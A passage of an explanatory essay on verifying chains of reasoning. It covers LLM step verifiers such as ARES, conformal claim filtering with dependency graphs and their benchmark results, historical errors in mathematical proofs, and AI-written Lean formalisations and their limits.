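Each later step multiplies this by its rating if the program keeps it, and by 1 minus its rating if not. With 20 earlier claims there are more than a million possible selections, so ARES samples them. To estimate the scores of all $m$ steps to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

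runs. For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and 90% confidence, that is 265 runs. The number grows very slowly with length, and 50 steps need only 346. The program can also reuse the model's answer whenever the same question comes up again, so in the experiments it needed only 3% to 31% of the ratings that the formula implies.

This guarantee covers only sampling error. ARES accurately estimates the score that the model's ratings imply, but if the model consistently approves a bad inference, more runs will not correct the mistake. The ratings are also coarse, because the model chooses among only seven labels. "Very likely" counts as 1 and the next label, "likely", as 0.8, so a doubt of 1% either disappears or becomes 20%. If each of ten steps is "likely" given the one before and impossible without it, the last step scores only 11%.

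ARES also samples the given claims independently. If each of the 1,024 claims in the obfuscated argument were assigned its correct probability, ARES would give the false conclusion a score of about 37%, the same misleading figure a judge gets by treating the claims' risks of error as unrelated.

### Long synthetic chains and ordinary mathematics

To test ARES on inherited errors, You and colleagues built ClaimTrees, a set of artificial derivations. The rules have forms such as VD → H3, meaning that anyone who has VD may derive H3. The researchers remove one rule that the derivation needs, so the step that uses it and every later step are unsound. In one example the rule AZ → SG doesn't exist:

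| Step | Sound? | ARES score | Score when all earlier steps count as premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive H3 from VD | Yes | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Derive AZ from H3 | Yes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Derive SG from AZ | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Derive C6 from SG | No | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A verifier that treats all earlier steps as premises catches the missing rule but accepts the next step, C6, because it follows from SG. ARES has already dropped SG, so it rejects C6 too. The sound steps score below 1 probably in part because ARES omitted each given claim from 5% of the runs.

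The next table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In these results, ARES always includes every given claim.

| Steps in the chain | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | One reading of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
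| 50 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

If half the steps were unsound, a verifier that approved everything would score about 0.33, and at 50 steps the simpler methods did hardly better than that. On the main ClaimTrees test, ARES scored 0.90 and reading the whole chain scored 0.63.

Results on recipes were similar. In one omelette recipe, the researchers deleted cilantro from the ingredients. ARES rejected chopping the cilantro, adding it to the bowl, beating the mixture and everything that followed, but accepted cutting the tomato, which didn't depend on the cilantro. The verifier that treated all earlier steps as correct rejected the first few affected steps, but approved every step from cooking the tomatoes onwards.

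These tests suit ARES very well. Each chain breaks at a known point, each inference is simple, and every step that depends on the error is labeled wrong. ARES is designed to judge such steps the same way. When the researchers instead inserted false steps that no later step depended on, the method that assumes earlier steps are correct and the method that reads the whole chain did about as well as ARES.

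ARES had little or no advantage on the more ordinary reasoning in PRMBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions with altered steps, and DeltaBench, which contains long chains of reasoning written by models. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Benchmark and judge | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | One reading of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
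| PRMBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.636 | 0.641 | 0.675 |
| DeltaBench, GPT-4o-mini | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| DeltaBench, Qwen3-4B | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.494 |

On PRMBench, asking the model to judge the whole solution worked as well as ARES with GPT-4o-mini and better than ARES with Qwen3-4B. On DeltaBench, this approach failed with GPT-4o-mini, apparently because the long chains confused the model, but judging each step on the assumption that all earlier steps were correct worked nearly as well as ARES. You et al. explain that natural datasets contain few inherited errors and don't always label them. A method that tracks inherited errors has little to gain when steps after the first error are left unjudged.

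They also used the scores to choose between an original PRMBench solution and its altered version. With only the last step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and no other method exceeded 31%. Guessing would give 50%, so many pairs probably tied and counted as failures. With the average score of all steps, the method that trusts earlier steps chose correctly 79% of the time and ARES 73%, a difference within the noise. ARES is therefore most useful for checking whether a particular late step, such as the final answer, has sound support.

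### Deleting claims without breaking the argument

ARES and PARC label errors but don't guarantee a particular error rate. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that guarantees one by using labelled examples to set a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied it to model-written texts, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe and extend their method. A program splits a text into claims and has a model answer the same question several more times. It scores each claim by how often the other answers support it, then deletes the claims that score below the threshold.

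Suppose that people have labelled the claims in 50 example texts, and that the target is 90%. For each text, the program finds how strict the threshold must be to leave no false claim. It sorts these 50 values from most lenient to strictest and chooses the 46th. If a new text comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that this threshold is strict enough is at least 46 in 51, or just over 90%. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$ and $n$ examples, and as long as no two values tie, the guarantee is

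$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\Pr[\text{no false claim remains}]\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The 90% refers to whole texts, not individual claims, so nine in ten filtered texts should contain no false claims. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and results may be much worse for a difficult type of question. It also requires enough examples. With only 50, no threshold can guarantee 99%, so the program would have to delete everything.

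Deleting claims independently works for a list, but in a chain of reasoning it can remove a step that later steps depend on. In one problem, John has two-hour physical therapy sessions twice a week for six weeks, at $125 an hour. After filtering, the solution was that John went 6 × 2 = 12 times and so paid 250 × 12 = $3,000. Both statements are true, but the filter had deleted the line calculating the $250 cost of each session, so a reader who hasn't done that calculation can't tell where the 250 comes from.

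Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore filter whole sections of the dependency graph:

1. GPT-4 splits the solution into claims, and GPT-4o draws arrows between them.
2. The program gives each claim a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative solutions. One version averages this with the median risk of the claims that depend on it.
3. For each possible threshold, the program removes the riskier claims and then any claim that has lost a direct or indirect premise.
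4. The program uses labelled solutions to choose a threshold at which the surviving claims are all correct and supported at the target rate.

In the example about John's therapy, this filter kept the line about the cost of each session. A simpler method filters the claims independently, then removes any whose support is gone. This also gives coherent solutions, but it overshoots the target and deletes more claims than necessary because the threshold doesn't account for the later removals.

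On competition problems from the MATH dataset, filtering claims with a dependency graph reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% factuality while keeping nearly 90% of them. A solution counted as factual only if its remaining claims were both true and supported. Under this stricter definition, filtering claims independently failed to reach its factuality targets. Treating each solution as a chain, with each claim dependent on the one before, kept fewer claims than the graph method at most targets.

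In the most direct comparison of the two filters, a model completed the filtered solutions. A new solution counted as correct only if all its claims and reasoning were correct. Without any filtered text to start from, the model made errors in 28% of its solutions.

| Target error rate of the filter | Errors after independent filtering | Errors after filtering by graph |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
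| 10% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 18.8% | 14% |

At the strictest target, 5%, independent filtering hardly helped, while filtering by graph removed nearly two thirds of the errors. The graph method's advantage was smaller at the other two targets, about five or six points.

Coherent solutions were also easier to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared pairs of filtered solutions to the same problem in which either both or neither contained a false claim. GPT-4o correctly judged whether a solution contained an error for 81% of those filtered by graph and 63% of those filtered independently. Most of the difference came from false alarms, some of which may have been reasonable complaints about missing steps. The researchers used models as verifiers and left tests with people to later work.

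Neither filter ensures that the final answer is kept. With either method, only 64% of the error-free solutions at the 10% target contained a correct final answer. One problem was to find the smallest number at which a square root is defined. The independent filter kept the answer, 11/2, but deleted the last algebra step before it. The graph filter kept that step but deleted the answer. A fact-checker can still use a biography with a line missing, but a reader of either filtered solution would have an incomplete calculation.

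### Graphs for biographies

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw graphs for the biographies that Min and colleagues used to test FActScore. The graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which a claim indirectly depends on itself. They attribute this to biographies having no inherent order.

This result supports the distinction between lists and chains, but it is weak evidence because the paper reports no figures. An ideal graph of a biography would have hardly any arrows, and the model could have drawn such a graph. In their published instructions for mathematics, however, the researchers told the model that unconnected claims were unlikely. If they used similar instructions for biographies, those instructions may have led the model to invent dependencies.

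### Learning better scores and stopping early

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that filtering by graph can delete up to 60% of true claims when the permitted error rate is below 10%. This happens largely because the risk score treats unusual claims as doubtful. In one example, a model correctly solved a problem with Vieta's formulas, which rarely appeared in the alternative solutions. The original filter deleted all 12 claims in the solution, although every one was true.

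Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a scorer that also uses a claim's position in the solution and its connections in the graph, among other information. With this scorer, the filter kept nine of those 12 claims. Training requires that small changes in the scores cause small changes in the result, so they replaced the filter's yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations. After training, they used the new scores in the original filter, so the filter's guarantee still holds.

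On 202 MATH problems, the largest improvement came at a target of 97% (a permitted error rate of 3%), where the filter kept 1.76 claims per problem, out of an average of 7.3, compared with 0.73 for the original, an increase of 141%. It narrowly missed that target. It met its targets at permitted error rates of 5% to 8%, where it kept 60% to 105% more claims than the original. At 1% and 2% it deleted every claim, because 81% of the solutions were correct and there were too few faulty ones to set a threshold. Without the graph, a trained scorer gave worse results than the old score, so the improvement depended on both the trained scorer and the graph.

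In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a risk threshold while the model is still writing. Their program scores the whole graph after each new claim and stops as soon as the risk exceeds the threshold, so it never removes a claim from the middle. At a target of 90%, it kept about 35% of the claims on MATH, 27% on GSM8K and 25% on a set of factual questions. Stopping early also loses any sound branch that the model would have written later.

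Their tests cast doubt on whether filtered solutions help models in general. With three small models, they compared filtering a finished solution by graph with stopping early, counting how many wrong answers each method repaired and how many right answers it spoiled. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, filtering repaired 12% of the wrong answers and spoiled 70% of the right ones, while stopping early repaired 43% and spoiled 16%. In all six combinations of model and problem set, filtering spoiled a larger share of the right answers than it repaired of the wrong ones.

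These results seem to contradict the fall in errors from 28% to 10%, but the experiments differ. Rubin-Toles and colleagues used a much stronger model and judged the whole solution. Wang and colleagues judged only the answer, against a reference that came from a further round of reasoning, and tested two of their three models on just 50 questions. A filtered solution may help a model strong enough to fill in the gaps but confuse a weaker one.

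Other recent systems also check steps during writing. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* applies the idea to physics and starts a new branch when a step fails a check. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a method similar to ARES but stricter, in which a step may use only given premises and conclusions that have already passed the check. One model translates the step into formal logic, and a program called a logic solver tests whether it follows.

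### When the graph is wrong

All of these methods rely on a graph that a model produces and may get wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues compared ten of GPT-4o's graphs with graphs they had drawn by hand. GPT-4o's graphs differed from theirs by fewer than two changes on average, and all ten met the conditions the method needs. Llama 3.1 70B's graphs differed by more than ten changes on average, and only four of the ten met the conditions. Llama sometimes drew graphs with cycles, even for mathematics.

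The conformal guarantee offers some protection against bad graphs. If people label the filtered examples directly, they will notice claims that have lost their support, and the program will choose a stricter threshold. The main effect of a bad graph is then that the program removes more true claims. The protection is weaker with a form of labelling that takes less work, in which people judge each claim on the assumption that the graph has correctly identified its support. PARC and ARES don't have this protection.

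In PARC, a missing premise can hide an error as well as cause a false alarm. In the straight-line problem, the solver found the right p but the wrong q, then added them. If the graph lacked the arrow from q to the sum, the program would have no basis for marking the sum as an inherited error. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise notes that a single wrong arrow at a step where several branches meet can contaminate the final answer.

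The longer a solution is, the more likely a model is to miss at least one link between a step and its premises. The solutions that Mukherjee and colleagues tested had about 11 such links. If a model finds each link with a probability of 97.5%, close to Llama 3.1 70B's best result, and its omissions are independent, it will find every link in about 76% of solutions of that length, but in only 8% of solutions with 100 links. Omissions did little harm in the short solutions tested. Giving three large models the reference premises instead of their own lists changed the accuracy of their error labels by at most 3.5 points.

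Longer solutions are harder to map. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled with outputs containing many claims. *LCoT-GV* (2026), which builds graphs for very long chains, describes models that repeat nearly the same step hundreds or thousands of times, so building the graph takes a lot of computation. It detects repeated passages and reuses the part of the graph already built for them. Newer models probably draw better graphs. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses one of them, GPT-5, to list premises much as PARC does.

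A step may rely on common knowledge that the author never wrote down, such as the fact that a father is a parent, and reading the text more accurately won't supply it. When a step doesn't follow from earlier statements, *VeriCoT* (2025) asks a model to propose the missing premises and keeps those that don't contradict those statements. A premise can pass this test and still be false, so someone has to check it as a separate claim. A missing case, like the one in the Hard2Verify proof, is even harder to catch, because every written step may be sound and every dependency correctly identified. The verifier will find the gap only by asking whether the proof covers every case to which the conclusion applies.

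## What the practice of mathematics shows

Mathematicians have checked chains of dependent steps for more than two thousand years, and they have recorded many of their failures. Their proofs also depend on one another, so a theorem can depend on hundreds of papers that no single person has read in full.

### What referees check

When an author submits a proof to a journal, the editor usually asks one or two specialists, called referees, to advise on whether the result is new, interesting and correct. Referees are unpaid, and journals generally hold the author responsible for correctness. A referee typically reads closely where trouble seems likely and moves quickly through familiar steps, as Weber's mathematicians did. In terms of a dependency graph, referees examine the arrows inside the paper but seldom recheck the results it cites from other papers.

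Famous results get more scrutiny. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Several mathematicians began checking it intensively. According to the AI company Anthropic, a reviewer asked Wiles a question two months later that exposed a critical gap. Wiles had no adequate answer, so the reviewer didn't have to refute anything. Wiles took a year to repair the proof, partly with Richard Taylor's help, and published the corrected 129-page version in 1995. A prize announced in 1908 for proving the theorem had attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, so a judge who missed only 1% of faulty proofs would have approved about six.

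Even a large panel of referees can't always fully verify a proof. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales submitted a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After about four years of work, twelve referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't certify all the calculations. Hales then organised a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

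The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is far longer. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Scientific American puts the proof at 15,000 pages, or closer to 10,000 by some counts, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, treats it as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, and anyone who used the theorem before the gap was closed was relying on an incomplete proof. Closing it took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages, according to the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

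### Errors that lasted for years

Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 of the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Kempe removed a region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours throughout a connected chain of, say, red and green regions.

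In Alfred Kempe's attempted proof of the four colour theorem, a region with five neighbours can need two colour swaps. Each swap is harmless alone, but the first can alter the chain that the second relies on, and together they can give two neighbouring regions the same colour. Percy Heawood showed this in 1890 with a map on which the method fails. Judges who each checked only one swap could have approved both. The theorem was still true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and it now has a formal proof.

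Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, later described two errors in his own work. A paper from the early 1990s depended on a lemma with a faulty proof. Voevodsky found the mistake around 2000 while lecturing on the paper, with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be repaired, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for the main results.

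The worse error was in a 1991 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov. Its main theorem was false. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample in 1998 but couldn't say which step of their proof was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced themselves that it didn't apply, so it wasn't clear who had made the mistake. Because Simpson hadn't located the error, Voevodsky could doubt the counterexample instead of the proof, and he went on believing the theorem until 2013.

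A gap can also survive in a result that people teach every year. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) concerns a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Scott Kominers had taught it dozens of times before software from Axiom Math flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Colleagues Kominers called found the assumption reasonable and supposed that Aumann knew it was true.

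Such cases can't show how common errors are, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. The cases also over-represent results that people use. A lemma is more likely to get a second reading if its author lectures on it, or if other researchers build on it, as happened with the theorem about prover-estimator debate. A faulty proof of a true theorem can last indefinitely, because the theorem won't contradict other results, as a false one often does eventually.

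### Naming every premise

In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport began to promote a stricter way of writing proofs. He had once tried to expand a half-page textbook proof for a class and was five pages in before he realised it was wrong. In his structured proofs, every step has a number and a justification, which either names the earlier steps and known facts the step uses or is itself a small structured proof one level down.

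The theorem that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is could look like this in such a style:

Assumption: n² is divisible by 3.

1. When divided by 3, n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2. (Arithmetic.)
2. The remainder isn't 1.
   - 2.1. If it were, n would equal 3k + 1 for some whole number k. (Definition of remainder.)
   - 2.2. Then n² would equal 3(3k² + 2k) + 1, which contradicts the assumption. (2.1 and algebra.)
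3. The remainder isn't 2.
   - 3.1. If it were, n would equal 3k + 2 for some whole number k. (Definition of remainder.)
   - 3.2. Then n² would equal 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, which contradicts the assumption. (3.1 and algebra.)
4. So n is divisible by 3. (1, 2 and 3.)

A hurried reader can stop at the four main steps, and a sceptical one can expand any of them. The author has written the dependency graph into the text, so a checker doesn't have to reconstruct it as the models in PARC did. A missing case is also easier to see. If the author had forgotten step 3, step 4 would cite only steps 1 and 2, and a judge who saw just those two would notice that a remainder of 2 was still possible.

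Structured proofs are longer than ordinary ones, and few mathematicians write them. People also still have to judge the lowest-level steps, where a justification such as "algebra" can hide a mistake.

### How Lean finds the faulty line

A formal proof applies the same idea at the level of the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the author states a theorem in a precise language and gives instructions for proving it. Lean turns the instructions into a complete derivation, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. The author can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) point out that people can safely use a library theorem without fully understanding its proof, because Lean accepts the citation only if they apply the theorem correctly.

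When a step fails, Lean shows where it failed and what remains to be proved there. Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, warn that expert readers can overlook an omitted case or a reference to a lemma that doesn't exist. In Lean, the omitted case remains as an unproved goal, and the nonexistent lemma produces an error message. According to the MIT notes, if someone changes a constant in the proof, the error messages identify exactly which later lemmas need attention.

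Lean also distinguishes native errors from inherited ones. An author who can't prove a step may leave a placeholder, and Lean will check everything after it as though the step were true. Later steps can therefore pass if they follow from the unproved one. But a command lists every axiom that a theorem ultimately depends on, and the list shows if a placeholder is among them. In *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community advises readers to make sure that the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

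An error message from a proof assistant shows the line where the formal argument is incomplete. Somebody still has to work out whether the original paper was wrong or the translator left out a detail.

All this relies on the kernel, which can itself have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. An older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix for Lean's kernel one hour after they received a report of the fault.

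Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Days later, de Moura reported that a search with help from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second kernel, caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can help, but it doesn't fully answer Paulson's point about proofs in ordinary use, because the mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs.

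By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that it accepts no contradictions if set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a mistake, so a translation into another programming language is a further check. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it, as Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

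A kernel bug can affect many proofs at once, whereas referees' oversights are more scattered. But a computer can recheck every proof after the bug is fixed, while referees can't review a century of journals again. For example, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the enormous theorem

In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and about 13 million lines of Lean. Humans guided the mathematics only by occasionally telling the agents what to prove next. Anthropic reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a dependency graph of theorem statements and stores the proofs separately, so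 many agents can work in parallel.

Dividing the work this way resembles factored evaluation, but without the usual loss of context. A formal statement contains, or refers precisely to, every definition and assumption that an agent needs to prove it, so the agents never had to guess what a neighbouring part of the argument meant.

The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If ordinary checking left each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%.

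*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. The run took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Axiom Math found more human errors while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, known as the enormous theorem. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom reports that most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. The team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, or roughly one for every 440 pages.

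The most serious flaw concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to prove that no simple group is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on an assertion that has counterexamples. According to Huxiu, the assertion is a closure claim, meaning that some operation never leads outside a given collection, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. With Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the classification, the team proved a new theorem to fill the gap. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification both still hold, but the flaw had been in the proof for 40 years.

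This is better evidence about undetected errors than anecdotes are, because the agents had to complete the whole argument, including parts that nobody had doubted. The count may still be too low, since a formal proof can take a different route around a faulty passage without anyone noticing the fault. The count also covers only one exceptionally important proof, and the error rate in ordinary papers could be quite different.

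A separate project, *FormaTheoria* (2026), formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. Han (韩, 2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the argument for the last theorem involves 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, with a longest chain of 458 layers. The project exposed conflicting definitions in two classic texts and wrong symbols and subscripts. Han notes that human readers often correct such slips without noticing them, which helps explain why they stay in print.

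The labour has changed enormously:

| Formal proof | Written by | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | About 20 work-years | 500,000 |
| Odd-order theorem, part of the classification | 15 people | 6 years | – |
| FormaTheoria's four theorems | AI agents and researchers | 7 months | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | Dozens of AI agents | 11 days | 13 million |
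| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 AI agents | 30 hours | – |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of AI agents | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The line counts are a poor measure of mathematical content, because AI-written code is often longer than necessary. Hales mentions a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. The times also don't include the decades that people spent finding the proofs and building the library.

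### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

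That slip is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the check. The Lean community warns that anyone can name a complicated statement after the Riemann hypothesis and prove it, even though the statement means something else.

Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was simple, because Mathlib already contained a version that its maintainers had reviewed, and a program confirmed that Claude's matched it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. It relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic ones carefully. He thinks the proof itself is the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described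 the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove.

This reasoning gives less assurance that the list isn't too long. "Every finite simple group is on the list" remains true even if someone adds things that aren't simple groups. *FormaTheoria* guards against this in one of its theorems by proving that the groups with a certain property are exactly the ones listed. If a definition were too broad or too narrow, one half or the other of this equivalence would be false.

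Checking definitions resembles checking facts much more than checking a proof does. A specialist can check each definition against a textbook, and the definitions take up only 5,600 lines, compared with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Some later definitions use earlier ones, but the specialist doesn't have to follow a 15,000-page argument.

The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper.

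Even when the theorems match, a correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original was sound.

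Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A bound in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the corresponding bound in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. The formal proof still establishes its theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) compared parts of Claude's proof with the literature and also found intermediate results that didn't match the cited papers, but found no mathematical error in the proof or the papers.

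Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation every time. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent people or models from translating ordinary papers faithfully.

### Arguments without agreed definitions

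Someone could write part of a policy argument in Lean. Suppose an official argues that a tax will reduce teenage smoking because it will raise the price of cigarettes, and higher prices reduce teenage smoking. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows. Both premises would appear in the list of axioms, since no library contains a proof of either, and the real dispute is whether they are true.

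The translation could also hide a fault in the argument. "Price" might mean the shop price in one premise and the price teenagers actually pay, including for smuggled cigarettes, in the other. If the translator used the same symbol for both, an invalid argument would pass as valid. Mathematicians can check whether a term has the same meaning in both places by looking up its definition, but people who argue about policy have no agreed definition.

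Outside mathematics, new evidence can also undermine an inference. A historian might infer from a letter sent from Paris that its author was there, then learn that the letter is a forgery. In Lean, adding a fact never invalidates a proof, so the checker can ignore everything the proof doesn't cite. Ought's judges couldn't safely ignore the rest of a film review.

Arguments about safety have the same weakness. An engineer might argue that a machine will be safe in use because it worked safely in tests and the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. A formal version would need an exact definition of "resemble", and two competent engineers could choose different ones. One definition might make the argument valid but leave it resting on a false premise, while the other might make the premise true but too weak to support the conclusion. Lean could check either version, but the engineers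 would still have to decide which one described the machine.
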